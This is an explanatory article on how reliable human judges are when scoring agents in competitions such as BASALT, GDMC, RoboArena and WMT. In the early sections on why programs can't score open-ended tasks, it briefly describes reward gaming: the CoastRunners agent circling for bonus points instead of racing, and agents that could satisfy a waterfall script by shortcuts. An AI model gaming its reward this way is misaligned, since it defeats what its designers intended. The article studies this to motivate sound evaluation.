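# How reliable human judges are when they score open-ended agent behaviour in competitions

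## Why some agent competitions need human judges

An AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions, step by step, in an environment such as a video game or a web browser. Researchers often compare agents in competitions. Usually a program keeps the score, because it can count what the goal requires, such as points, wins or distance covered. A smaller group of contests has tasks that nobody knows how to score with a program, such as building a house that suits the village around it. The organisers of these contests ask people to watch the agents and decide which did better, so the prizes and any claim of progress depend on how well those people judge.

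### Open-ended behaviour

A good example is BASALT, a series of competitions that began in 2021 and is set in Minecraft, a game in which players explore a world made of blocks and build things by placing and removing them. In one task, agents started in the mountains with a water bucket and a few tools. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reprints the full instruction, which was to "build a beautiful waterfall" within five minutes and then move somewhere to "take a scenic picture" of it. Minecraft has no camera, so the picture is whatever the agent has in view when it ends its attempt.

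Researchers commonly train game-playing agents with a reward function, a rule that scores what the agent has done. This suits some Minecraft tasks well because a program can easily check whether the agent has obtained a particular item. The 2022 organisers also ran an introductory task, obtaining a diamond shovel, in which a program gave the agent points for each new stage in the chain of materials and tools, and 2,048 points for the shovel.

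A script for the waterfall task might reward the agent for emptying its bucket so that water falls. An agent could earn that reward by tipping water off a ledge one block high and finishing with its view blocked by a rock. A second condition could require falling water in the final view, but if the script checked only that, an agent could walk up to an existing waterfall and stop. This is a realistic worry, because the organisers' own baseline agent, which learned by copying human players, tended to go near waterfalls without making any (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*). Requiring both conditions and a minimum height prevents both shortcuts, but it also rejects a low, wide cascade that might have made the best picture. The script still does not measure whether the result is scenic.

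Here, behaviour is open-ended when many different attempts can satisfy the written task and nobody can write a reward function that identifies the good ones. Variety alone isn't enough, since chess games vary enormously but the rules determine who won.

Programming the feedback is hard because the designer must list in advance the possible outcomes, or the constraints on how the agent should reach them, as Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) point out in *BEDD*. They warn that a yes/no check on whether a waterfall exists would ignore the choice of location and the quality of the photograph. They do count some simple things, such as right mouse clicks as a stand-in for blocks placed, which helps to spot an agent that never built anything. But they advise against training on such counts, because agents can easily exploit them. Shah and colleagues retell the standard example of an agent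 in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that found it could circle forever collecting bonus points and never finish the race. They attribute this to a training process that treats the reward function as the full definition of good behaviour, when it is only evidence, possibly flawed, of what the designer wanted.

A program that could score waterfalls well would itself be a reward function, and the task would no longer be one of the hard ones. Shah and colleagues call human evaluation an "unavoidable evil" for roughly this reason: any other metric would probably need the formal specification that the task lacks. In *Generative Design in Minecraft (GDMC)*, Salge, Canaan and colleagues (2018) similarly explain that their settlement-building competition uses judges because creative work has no formalised criteria.

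One compromise is to train a model to predict human votes and use it to score the agents. Milani and colleagues propose this for quick feedback during development, while still requiring people for the final evaluation. It saves labour, but the model will also learn any flaws in the votes, so their quality still matters.

### From the brief to the winner

The details differ between contests, but the usual order is this:

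1. The organisers write a brief, which is the description of the task, and give it to both the competitors and the judges.
2. The competitors build their agents and submit them.
3. The organisers run every agent in worlds that it has not met before. Each world grows from a seed, a number that fixes the starting surroundings, so that two agents can face the same mountainside. One complete attempt by an agent at a task is an episode, which judges usually see as a video or a log.
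4. A judge, meaning a person who has read the brief, looks at two episodes and decides which is better, or calls a draw. The recorded result is a vote. In some contests the judge instead gives marks to one agent's work at a time.
5. A statistical model turns the votes into a rating for each agent, a number that it estimates from the agent's wins, losses and draws.
6. If there are several tasks, the organisers put the ratings on a common scale and combine them.
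7. The organisers sort the agents by the result and publish the list, which is the leaderboard. After checking that the top entries kept to the rules, they name a winner.

A leaderboard shows only the final score, so readers can't tell from it whether two judges understood the brief differently or whether the seed happened to suit one agent.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent the results would be if the judging were repeated, and validity is how well the results measure what the brief asked for. People often confuse the two, partly because agreement between judges is easy to compute and feels like proof that they are right.

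Suppose the brief asks an agent to build a house in the village's style without harming the village. Ten judges watch two episodes. In one, the agent builds a large, handsome tower and breaks a neighbour's wall in the process. In the other, it builds a plain cottage that matches the houses next to it. All ten judges vote for the tower. Ten new judges with the same taste would vote the same way, so the result is highly reliable, but it is wrong because the judges rewarded size instead of what the brief asked for. Collecting more votes from similar people would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

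In the opposite case, which is less dramatic but probably just as common, three judges have read the waterfall brief carefully and weigh exactly what it asks for. The two agents are close in skill, and each judge sees one pair of episodes from a different seed. Two judges vote for the first agent and one for the second. Three equally careful judges with three other seeds might well reverse that result. The judging is unbiased, because the better agent would come out ahead over a very large number of such panels. But the contest has only one panel, so its leaderboard is close to random.

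Before the competition, the BASALT organisers, Shah and colleagues, conceded that nobody could recreate their scores exactly, because different people judge differently. But they expected the scores to be reliable enough that a repeat of the evaluation would give similar results. They were less concerned that judges might overweight unimportant features, arguing that competitors should try to please the judges regardless of what the organisers care about. This is a reasonable rule for awarding a prize, since it applies to every competitor. It works less well when someone cites the leaderboard as evidence that an agent can do the task, and the organisers themselves said that in real applications the judgements would need to reflect real value.

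### What makes one verdict differ from another

Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a single match as two agents, one task, one seed and one human judge. Change any of these and the vote may change. It may also change if the same judge sees the same two videos next week. So verdicts vary for at least five reasons:

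- The agent: some agents really are better than others. This is the only variation that a leaderboard is supposed to show.
- The episode: the same agent does better on one attempt than on the next. One seed may start it on a cliff and another in a gully, and many agents choose their actions partly at random, so even a fixed seed does not guarantee the same attempt twice.
- The task: an agent that is good at finding caves may be hopeless at penning animals.
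- The judge: people differ in how severe they are, and also in what they like.
- The occasion: the same person may judge differently when tired, or after watching a run of terrible attempts.

Some of this variation cancels out when two agents are compared, because a severe judge is severe on both and a difficult seed makes the task harder for both. Effects that differ between agents don't cancel, such as a judge's preference for one agent's building style or a seed that suits one agent's way of moving.

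Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics that the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, keeps account of these sources separately. For a ranking, only the variation that shifts agents relative to one another counts as error. For a pass mark, general severity and difficulty count too. The rule for how error shrinks, which *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) sets out compactly for a quite different kind of rating, is to divide each source of variation by the number of conditions that the final score averages over. Take a contest with *T* tasks and *E* episodes per task, in which *J* judges all score everything. The error variance of an agent's average score is then

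$$\sigma^2_{\text{error}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{T E} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{T E J}$$

Each σ² on the right measures how much that source changes agents' scores relative to one another, and "rest" covers the occasion and all unexplained variation. The task term counts as error only if the leaderboard is meant to generalize to tasks outside the contest. If each judge does all their scoring in one sitting, their mood on that occasion affects all their scores, and only more judges or more sittings will average it out.

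*J* does not appear in the first two terms, so adding judges to the same episodes doesn't reduce the error from luck in those episodes or from the choice of tasks. In an invented example with one task, ignoring the task term, the episode variance is 4, the judge variance is 1 and the remaining variance is 5. With two episodes per agent and five judges, each agent gets ten scores and the error variance is 2.7. Raising the number of judges to fifty gives each agent a hundred scores but only lowers the error variance to 2.07. Keeping five judges and showing them twenty episodes per agent also takes a hundred scores, but lowers it to 0.45. Pairwise votes go through a rating model first, so the arithmetic is different, but more votes on a video of one lucky waterfall still can't correct for that luck.

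Medical examiners have long dealt with this problem. In *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* (Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues, 2021), anaesthetists managed simulated emergencies while two trained raters scored each performance. Among ten doctors who faced the same two emergencies, general differences between the doctors made up 24% of the variation in behaviour and teamwork scores. Another 46% came from doctors doing well in one emergency and badly in the other. The scores' reliability was 0.43, where 1 means perfectly repeatable. The study's figures imply that unlimited raters watching the same two emergencies would raise this to about 0.51, whereas ten emergencies with a single rater would raise it to 0.61. Ten doctors are too few for precise estimates, but it is clear that adding emergencies improves reliability more than adding raters.

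Adding judges sometimes improves reliability more than adding episodes. In *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments*, which analysed ratings of 299 students in clinical settings, differences between raters accounted for 59% of the variation, and adding raters helped far more than having the same rater observe a student again. So organisers can't know in advance whether to spend their money on more judges or more episodes. They have to measure the sources of variation in their own contest, and a single figure for agreement between judges won't separate those sources.

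A large number of votes can also come from a small number of judges, and five hundred votes from five people still reflect only five sets of tastes. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that, on one dataset, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis treated each rater as the same person across items.

### Where the evidence comes from

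Minecraft agent competitions are the closest match to the question, since their judges watch agents at work or walk through what the agents have built. In studies of game-playing agents, people watch recordings of programs and humans at play and say which player seems more skilful or more human. In machine translation campaigns, people rank or score many systems' translations of the same sentences, and these campaigns have run long enough to try several judging methods. Language-model arenas are public websites where anyone can vote between the outputs of two unnamed AI models, so they supply very large numbers of votes. Sports and music juries do not judge AI, but they score performers one after another and leave long records, which researchers can use to check whether the order of appearance changed the marks.

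## The brief, the episodes and the people who judge them

BASALT used the same four tasks in 2021 and 2022, but in the second year the organisers used a different kind of judge and changed the judging form in at least one way. They published the 2022 briefs, seeds, form and votes, so readers can fairly easily reconstruct the information that judges had.

### The four briefs

Milani and colleagues reprint the 2022 briefs as competitors saw them. In the shortest brief, the agent must look for a cave and end the episode once it is inside one. The agent has three minutes and may not dig down from the surface. The waterfall brief allows five minutes.

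The brief for the animal pen is closer to a checklist. The agent starts in or near a village with fences, gates and food that attracts animals. It has five minutes to build a pen beside one of the houses and get at least two animals of the same species into it. Only five species count. The pen needs a gate and must not hold a second species, though the agent may kill any animal that wanders in by accident. The agent must not harm the village by taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, or attacking villagers.

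In the house-building task, the agent has twelve minutes to build a house in the style of the village, in a suitable place and again without doing harm. It then has to turn around slowly so that the judges can see all the walls and the roof. A clarification adds that the house need not copy its neighbours exactly and that the organisers prefer slight deviations.

None of the briefs includes weights for its requirements. Suppose one agent builds a neat pen but never catches an animal, while another gets two cows into a crooked pen after trampling somebody's farm. The judges have to decide for themselves which failure is worse. So some of the disagreement between judges comes from the brief, and more careful judging wouldn't remove it.

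Judges don't always read the same brief as competitors. In 2021 AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest, told competitors that the judges of their videos would get the same task descriptions. By 2022 the two versions differed slightly. Competitors read that the agent should press the Escape key to take its picture of the waterfall, but the judges' form, which Milani and colleagues reproduce, still had the 2021 rule that the agent takes the picture by throwing a snowball. The form's description of the house task also left out the remark about slight deviations. These slips applied to every agent, so they probably didn't change the ranking much. Still, a judge who thought the best house was a perfect copy would have marked down the slight deviations that the organisers hoped to see.

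### Two videos from one seed

The organisers ran each submitted agent in worlds generated from held-out seeds, which competitors had not been able to practise on. Milani and colleagues mention ten seeds per task in their account of the contest, but their later dataset paper lists eleven. The organisers made sure that every village in the pen task had farm animals nearby, because snowy regions have none.

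Two of the organisers also recorded themselves doing the tasks in the same worlds, and they added an agent that chose its actions at random. With the agents of the top 13 teams and the organisers' baseline, this made 17 entrants.

Both videos in a match came from the same seed, but there were only ten seeds. If each entrant made one video per seed, there were about 170 videos for each task. With roughly 760 votes per task, each video was judged about nine times on average. Another thousand votes would mostly have gone to the same videos, so they would have done little to average out the luck in those episodes. The seeds are also public now, and new agents could be trained on them, so later comparisons with the 2022 entrants are fair only if developers choose not to do this.

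A judge who opened the form got one of the four tasks at random. The page had the task description, some example videos of good attempts (which can themselves influence a judge) and the two videos for the match, marked left and right. The judge then worked through three sets of answers:

1. Direct questions about what each player had achieved. For the waterfall, the judge ticked whether the player had created one, and whether the video ended with that waterfall in view. For the house, the judge ticked whether the player had harmed the village.
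2. Comparative questions, with the options left, draw, right and not applicable. The waterfall form had four, on who moved more efficiently, chose the better location, took the better picture and seemed more human-like. The house form had seven, covering such things as stray blocks, building materials and how well the house matched the village.
3. The overall verdict, which was left, right or draw, and a written justification of at least 100 characters. Judges wrote about 37 words on average, comfortably more than the minimum.

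Only the overall verdict counted towards the ranking. Milani and colleagues report 27,905 comparisons, about nine for each form, because they include the other answers. Nine answers from one person about one pair of videos help show why an agent lost, but they are much weaker evidence than nine separate votes.

Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, planned the feature questions because a team with a low score would otherwise have no idea what had gone wrong. On the 2022 form, judges answered these questions before giving their overall verdict, and some of them had little to do with the brief. The waterfall brief doesn't mention efficient movement, and none of the briefs requires an agent to look human. A judge who has just answered questions about both may well let them influence the verdict. This was less of a risk in 2021, at least for human-likeness,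 because the organisers awarded a separate prize for it and Shah and colleagues had people compare agents on it separately.

Judges also probably didn't watch all the footage. Two house episodes that run to the time limit last 24 minutes, yet judges spent just over six minutes on an average house form, including the questions and the writing. Two full-length cave episodes last six minutes, and judges spent five minutes on the form. Agents can end an episode early, and human players typically found a cave in about a minute, so many videos must have been shorter than the limit. But unless nearly all of them were, some judges skipped ahead. Skipping hardly matters when one agent stands still throughout, but it matters more when the brief forbids harming the village, because the damage may take two seconds in the middle of a video.

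### Contractors and crowd workers

The 2021 contest had two rounds of judging. In the first, any visitor to the website could vote, including competitors, and each vote entered the voter in a lottery for five $100 prizes. For the second, the organisers planned to send the top 50 agents to paid contractors who were not competing. AIcrowd said this was meant to reduce sabotage and noise in the ranking that decided the contest prizes.

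Shah and colleagues report that the final ranking was completely different from the public one, which they attribute to a shortage of public votes. A ranking based on too few votes is unreliable and would differ from almost any other, so the difference doesn't show that the two groups of judges disagreed. They needed thousands of comparisons for the final scores and thank eight contractors for providing them, so each must have judged hundreds of matches on average.

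In 2022 the organisers, Milani and colleagues, wanted more judges than the previous year's small pool, so they recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They screened the judges in three ways.

Workers needed at least 10,000 completed jobs on the site, of which clients had accepted 99%. They then took a multiple-choice quiz about Minecraft, with questions such as which creatures can hurt a player and which items a player can eat. To pass, they had to tick or leave blank at least 65% of the boxes correctly. Random ticking would get about half of them right, so the quiz keeps out people who have never seen the game but few others. Finally, the organisers read the written justifications and removed 417 answers (12%) with duplicated or irrelevant text, leaving 3,049 from 65 workers.

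Milani and colleagues found the justifications very helpful for this purpose and recommend them to other contests. They make it easy to spot a worker who pastes the same sentence into every form, but a worker who writes a fluent paragraph about the first thirty seconds is harder to spot. The check has also become weaker because a chatbot can now write a plausible justification for a video that nobody watched.

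None of this screening tested whether a worker could tell a better episode from a worse one. The organisers could check this roughly afterwards, because the pool included expert humans and a random agent. Milani and colleagues suggest looking at whether the random agent does badly on everything except avoiding harm. In the overall ranking it came last, and the two humans came top. So the judges as a group could recognise very large differences, but this tells us little about how well they separated two mediocre agents, and most of the contest consisted of such pairs.

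The organisers paid $3.75 per answer, expecting each to take 15 minutes. Answers took about five minutes on average, so the pay came to nearly $44 an hour. A flat fee per answer rewards speed, although workers had to maintain a high acceptance rate, which discourages obvious rushing. The judging cost $14,849 in total, or $4.87 per valid answer.

Sixty-five judges average out personal taste better than eight, but the effective number was smaller. About ten workers gave more than 100 answers each, so together they supplied at least a third of the votes. The busiest gave about a tenth of all votes. Eight contractors who each judge hundreds of matches may have an advantage because they get to know the range of performances and can settle on a standard. That makes their votes more consistent, but an odd standard would affect the whole ranking.

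### Why there were fewer draws

The most visible difference between the two years is how often judges called a draw. Milani and colleagues put the draw rate in 2021 at 80%. They don't break this down by task, and Shah and colleagues' account of the 2021 contest gives no draw rate. In 2022 judges called a draw in 28% of cave matches, 31% of waterfall matches, and 44% of matches in each of the pen and house tasks. This comes to 37% over all four tasks.

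One possible explanation is that the agents had improved. In 2022 competitors could start from VPT, a large model that OpenAI had trained on videos of people playing Minecraft, and Milani and colleagues report that all the solutions could now get around the game world. They differed in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. In 2021 the submissions had made so little progress on the house task that they all scored about the same, and a draw is the correct verdict when two agents both wander about and build nothing.

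The 2022 figures partly support this. Judges called more draws on pens and houses, where most agents made little or no progress, than on caves and waterfalls. The same pool of judges used much the same form for all four tasks, so the difference probably comes from the episodes. But the difference is only 13 to 16 percentage points, and even the draw rate for pens in 2022 was 36 points below the 2021 rate. Better agents don't always produce fewer draws either, since two agents that both find a cave within a minute are hard to rank.

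The entrants also differed between the two years. The 2022 pool included two expert humans and a random agent, none of which appears on the 2021 leaderboard, and matches against them are easy to judge. If all 17 entrants had been paired equally often, a third of matches would have involved at least one of those three. Even if none of those matches had ended in a draw and the rest had kept the old draw rate of 80%, the overall rate would have been about 54%, still well above 37%. The organisers instead chose the matches that were most informative about the ratings, but the pairing was still fairly even. Six entrants, including these three, met one another in 394 matches, compared with 336 under equal pairing. The extra entrants could therefore explain a good part of the fall in draws, but probably not all of it.

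The remaining possible explanations are the judges and the form. Milani and colleagues say that the change from contractors to Mechanical Turk workers may account for the difference. A contractor who has watched many failed attempts at a waterfall may stop caring which of two failures is slightly better, while a crowd worker may worry that answering "draw" will look lazy and hurt their acceptance rate. The written justification, which seems to have been new in 2022, could have had a similar effect, because anyone who has to write a hundred characters about two videos will usually notice some difference between them. The feature questions could also have drawn attention to small differences, but they are a weaker explanation because the 2021 organisers had planned them too.

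The votes from these two years don't show the separate effects of the new judges and the new form, because both were introduced at the same time. A proper test would be to show the 2021 videos to Mechanical Turk workers, half of them with the justification and half without. Neither retrospective reports such a test.

Milani and colleagues are only partly right to count decisive votes as more informative and to take the lower draw rate as a point in favour of their setup. In one sample justification they print, from a waterfall match, the judge said that the left player couldn't even climb the side of a mountain, while the right player hadn't finished the task but at least seemed to know how to move around. These comments favour the right player for a reasonable reason, but they only give information about how well the two agents moved.

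Judges had to mark the questions about location and picture as a draw if neither player had made a waterfall, but the form had no such rule for the overall verdict. One careful judge could extend the rule and call the whole match a draw, and another could vote for the better walker. Adding a sentence to the instructions to settle this might have changed the draw rate by many points.

### Judging robots and chatbots

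Two robot benchmarks with similar names, *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) and *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), use much the same method to compare policies. Policies are the learned programs that control a robot, and they are the agents here. *RoboArena* had people at seven universities run policies on real robot arms, while *RobotArena ∞* showed online workers videos of simulated robots. Both were inspired by Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, the best-known language-model arena.

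| Contest | Who writes the brief | Who judges | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASALT 2021, final round | The organisers | A small pool of paid contractors | Two videos from the same seed |
| BASALT 2022 | The organisers | 65 screened crowd workers | Two videos from the same seed, side by side |
| RoboArena | The judge | Robotics researchers, who may also be competitors | A real robot attempting the task twice, under two unnamed policies |
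| RobotArena ∞ | Whoever labelled the original robot recording | Crowd workers who passed a judging test | Two videos from the same simulated scene, side by side |
| LMArena | The judge | Any visitor to the site | Two answers to one prompt, from unnamed models |

In RoboArena, the same person sets the task, runs the policies and judges them. The evaluator requests two policies from a central server, arranges some objects in front of the robot and writes an instruction, such as to close a drawer. They run the first policy, restore the scene as closely as they can, and run the second. Then they give each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, say which they preferred and write down why.

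A judge who wrote the brief is unlikely to misunderstand it, and the tasks are far more varied than BASALT's four. Atreya and colleagues collected 612 comparisons for their paper, and Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) lists 3,883 evaluation sessions up to July 2026. But the ranking depends on which tasks people in these labs happen to try and on what each of them counts as better. Evaluators regularly gave both policies the same progress score and still preferred one, often because it moved more quickly or confidently. In one session both policies closed a drawer most of the way, and the evaluator preferred the one that had not stopped halfway to deal with some plastic food.

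The bigger worry is that the judges have a stake in the result. A team earns a credit for every comparison it runs, which it can use to have its own policy compared. This solves the problem of paying for the judging, but BASALT's organisers ruled out this arrangement for their final round. Atreya and colleagues rely instead on blinding the evaluators, who see only the network address of the computer that runs each policy. Since teams normally host their own policies, a team assigned its own could presumably recognise the address. Atreya and colleagues say they have not studied what happens when evaluators deliberately try to distort the results.

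*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports a milder form of the problem, in which some teams volunteered to assess policies but often failed to complete their assigned evaluations. The RoboArena leaderboard now flags policies with few samples. This helps if the missing evaluations are random, but not if evaluators are more likely to abandon a session when they dislike the result.

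Jangir and colleagues went back to Mechanical Turk, with a better entrance test than BASALT's Minecraft quiz because it tests judging rather than knowledge of the game. New workers judge ten pairs of videos with known answers and must get at least eight right. Someone who guesses at random has about a one in eighteen chance of passing. The pairs have obvious winners, so the test can't show how well a worker will judge close ones.

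Before voting, workers also describe what each robot did, whereas BASALT's judges wrote their justification last. Writing first seems better, because it is hard to describe an attempt without watching it, and judges who have already chosen can easily invent a reason. Jangir and colleagues report that requiring written justifications made the judgements more accurate, although they don't say by how much. They also defend using non-experts by arguing that robots are ultimately meant to serve ordinary people. This is a fair argument for tasks like putting a carrot on a plate, which anyone can assess.

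In LMArena the brief is whatever the visitor types. The site sets no common standard for votes, so it makes little sense to ask whether a visitor has applied the brief correctly. The visitor also sees only the finished answers. If an answer contains a factual error that the visitor doesn't recognise, nothing on the page will reveal it, whereas a BASALT judge can at least see whether there is a waterfall. From early on, LMArena voters could record a draw as either a tie or a verdict that both answers were bad. If the 2022 BASALT form had offered the same choice, the organisers could have told how many of their 1,135 draws were between two failures.

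When each judge writes their own brief, no two judges see the same match, so the votes alone can't show how often people agree. In BASALT, 17 entrants and ten seeds allow 1,360 different matches per task, nearly twice the number of votes, so few matches can have had a second judge. RobotArena ∞ has six policies in 70 scenes, which makes 1,050 possible matches, and it collected 8,749 votes, about eight per match. That is enough to measure how often its workers agree.

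## Comparing two episodes or scoring one at a time

BASALT's organisers asked judges to choose between two videos, but they could have asked for a mark out of ten for each video. The format affects what readers can conclude from the leaderboard.

A judge who compares two episodes only has to consider those two, while a judge who scores episodes one at a time has to apply the same standard to all of them. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), a paper on judging chatbots, makes this argument against Likert scales, on which judges give a number in a short range such as 1 to 5.

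However, comparisons don't measure absolute quality. An agent can win every match because its rivals never leave the starting point. A vote doesn't record the margin either, so a slight preference counts as much as an overwhelming one. Organisers can partly fix this by adding entrants of known quality. BASALT's ranking included two expert humans, so readers can see how far the best agent fell short of a competent player. If the organisers reused the same tasks, seeds and human recordings in a later year, the two sets of ratings would share a reference point.

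Marks record how good each agent was and how far apart they were, but only if judges use the numbers in the same way. Suppose four judges mark two agents. One judge gives the first agent 8 and the second 2, and the other three all give them 4 and 5. The first agent wins on average, by 5 to 4.25, although three of the four judges preferred the second. The average should reflect the lone judge's wide margin if that judge noticed a real difference of that size, but if the judge simply tends to give extreme marks, that habit has decided the result. Comparing marks from different years is even riskier, since the panel may have changed and the judges who stayed may have become harder to impress.

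### Marks out of ten in GDMC

GDMC, the settlement-building competition, has used marks since its first round in 2018. Competitors submit a program that builds a whole settlement on a Minecraft map. In the first year the organisers ran four programs on three maps that no competitor had seen: fairly level ground with a river, a dense jungle and a mountainous island. Judges didn't watch the building. They received the finished maps and walked around in them as a player would, then gave 0 to 10 in each of four categories:

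- Adaptability: does the settlement suit its terrain, and does it change from map to map?
- Functionality: can a player walk everywhere, find food and stay safe from monsters?
- Evocative narrative: does the place suggest who lives there and how it grew?
- Aesthetics: do the buildings look as if they belong together, without jarring mistakes?

The organisers also described what the scores mean. A 0 is for a design that shows no consideration of the criterion, and 1 to 4 are for designs that address some aspects of it. A 5 is for a design at the level of a naive human, one that a visitor wouldn't be surprised to learn a person had built. Scores from 6 to 9 are for expert work, such as a settlement that a group of architects and city planners had designed over a year, and a 10 is for superhuman work.

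*The AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft* (Salge, Green and colleagues, 2021) reports average scores from eight judges. The winner got 4.38 and the others 3.08, 2.55 and 2.20. No program got more than 3.17 for narrative. A ranking would have hidden this shared weakness, because some program always comes first. The organisers responded to the low narrative scores by adding a bonus challenge, in which the program also writes a chronicle of its settlement.

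In the original proposal, Salge and colleagues contrasted their plan with contests that only ask judges which of two game levels they prefer. They wanted several categories so that competitors would have to balance different requirements. But a contest can have several criteria without using marks, as BASALT does with its comparative questions.

According to the report on the first year, the organisers also wanted to track the programs' improvement over several years, which does require marks. They attached descriptions to the numbers so that a rise in the average would show that the programs had improved. They also made the scale finer than the research literature advises, to leave room for work below, at and above human level.

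Van der Staaij, Prins and colleagues (2023) report in *Believable Minecraft Settlements by Means of Decentralised Iterative Planning* that their program, which won in 2022, got the highest marks in the competition's history in every category, including 6.83 for narrative and 7.08 for aesthetics. Every judge put it first, so it was clearly the best entry of its year. But the organisers describe a 7 as the sort of settlement that professionals might spend a year on, and the judges' comments on this one mentioned floating foundations and odd furniture. The judges may well have given it high marks because it was so much better than the other entries.

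Judges' own accounts are further evidence that they don't use the scale as the organisers describe it. *Impressions of the GDMC AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft* (Salge, Aranha and colleagues, 2021) collects accounts from judges and competitors. One judge, Quinn Kybartas, roughly ranked the entries first and added the numbers as an afterthought. Kybartas also found the jump from 5 for a naive human to 6 for a team of experts bizarre, and didn't know how to mark anything in between. Another judge, Michael Cook, expected not to need the marks from 5 to 10 for a very long time and wanted finer distinctions between 1, 2 and 3, but a year later the winner averaged about 7 in two categories.

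Both said they might prefer just to rank the year's entries. If judges decide on an order first and then choose numbers to fit it, their marks are comparisons within that year's entries, so comparing averages from different years tells us little.

By then the organisers also had doubts about scoring. They said they avoided ranking partly because there may be no single best generator, and they admitted it was "somewhat ironic" to reduce creative work to a number. Some community members suggested dropping winners and holding a festival of ideas instead. Many competitors cared more about the judges' written comments than about their scores.

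Ruck Thawonmas, who advised a competing team, complained that judges spent different amounts of time judging, as videos that some of them posted of their 2020 sessions suggested. Thawonmas also doubted that they had found every important feature. The organisers encourage judges to walk through each settlement but can't check that they do, and Cook mentioned spending a lot of time flying around. A judge who flies over a settlement can see the roofs well but may miss problems at ground level, such as a blocked door.

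Thawonmas proposed that each team submit a video tour of its settlement, so that every judge would see certain things, but teams would naturally leave out the worst parts. Comparing settlements instead of scoring them one at a time wouldn't ensure even inspection either, because a judge could still spend ten minutes in one and two in the other. BASALT's recordings at least give every judge the same footage.

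Walking through settlements also takes so long that the organisers ran each program only once per map, so what the judges see depends a lot on luck. Tristan Smith, another judge, considered a program that chooses between two grand centrepieces, such as a monorail and an open-pit mine. If it chooses at random, there is a one in eight chance that a particular centrepiece appears on none of the three maps. Smith pointed out that this discourages competitors from building programs with much variety.

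### How translation contests changed their method

Machine translation evaluations have used both formats on a much larger scale. One, run by the annual conference WMT, covers many language pairs. Until 2016, its judges ranked several translations of the same sentence from best to worst.

When judges see only some of the systems at a time, a system may face mostly strong rivals and lose more often than it would against the full set. Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014), in *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, proposed using TrueSkill, a rating method from online gaming that accounts for each opponent's strength. WMT adopted it that year.

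This made the ranking fairer, but a TrueSkill rating estimates relative ability, so it doesn't measure how good the translations are. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) also points out that it is hard to show judges many translations at once when the texts are whole documents. In 2016 WMT tried direct assessment, in which a judge scores one translation at a time from 0 to 100. The trial put the systems in much the same order as ranking had, and also measured how good they were. WMT made direct assessment its official method in 2017.

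Direct assessment worked less well as the systems improved, because a quick reader can easily miss a subtle error in a fluent sentence. Markus Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark and classify the errors in output from the 2020 campaign, a method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), they report that the resulting ranking differed substantially from the one WMT's crowd workers had produced, and that it placed human translations clearly ahead of machine translations.

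MQM is expensive because it needs experts who can classify errors. In 2024 WMT switched to a cheaper compromise, Error Span Annotation (ESA). Annotators mark each error as minor or major, without classifying it, and then give the translation a score from 0 to 100. WMT (2025) describes this score as a direct assessment, which marking the errors prepares the annotator to make. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators used ESA for all but two of the human-judged language pairs in the 2025 campaign. The other two used MQM.

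Marking errors only helps if annotators look for them carefully. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares WMT's annotations with those of highly skilled translators who used a more thorough method called RATE. WMT's annotators, who used ESA, marked only 21% of the errors that the RATE translators found, but a separate set of ESA annotations covered 52%. Since the method was the same, much of the difference must come from the people or the care they took. Some of the errors that only the RATE translators marked may be matters of taste, so WMT's annotators may have missed less than 79% of the real errors.

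In 2026 the campaign went back to showing annotators several translations together. WMT (2026) announced this as one of the year's largest changes, and also promised not to drop weak systems because of automatic scores before people had judged them. WMT told entrants in a related contest that the method is a contrastive version of ESA. Annotators still mark errors and score each translation separately, but they can see the competing translations as they do so. To save labour, WMT planned to show annotators the weaker systems less and less as judging went on.

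### Tests of both formats

Most studies that have tried both formats found that people agree more when they compare two episodes than when they score one at a time. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), participants judged computer-generated gestures for talking characters using each method in turn. Comparisons were more reliable and took 25 seconds each, while ratings took 31. But those times are for a single judgement, and comparing ten agents with one another takes 45 judgements. The rankings from the two formats were also only moderately similar, so the choice of format could change the winner.

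*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports a similar advantage in agreement when people compare captions. To make the formats comparable, the researchers converted each person's ratings into comparisons and dropped every pair with equal ratings. They measured agreement between raters with kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.7 to 1.0 for the converted ratings and from 0.8 to 1.0 when people chose directly between two captions of the same image. The ratings did slightly worse even though dropping the ties probably helped them, since many equal ratings must have been close calls.

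In the most relevant test for open-ended tasks, five experts judged three categories of painting on five qualities, both by comparing pairs and by scoring paintings one at a time. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that the experts agreed more when comparing pairs in at least 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. The advantage was largest for overall quality and for *yijing*, roughly the mood or spirit of a painting, and smallest for colour. The paper's explanation is that comparisons help most when the criterion is vague. If so, they should help more in judging a waterfall's beauty than in judging whether a pen contains two cows.

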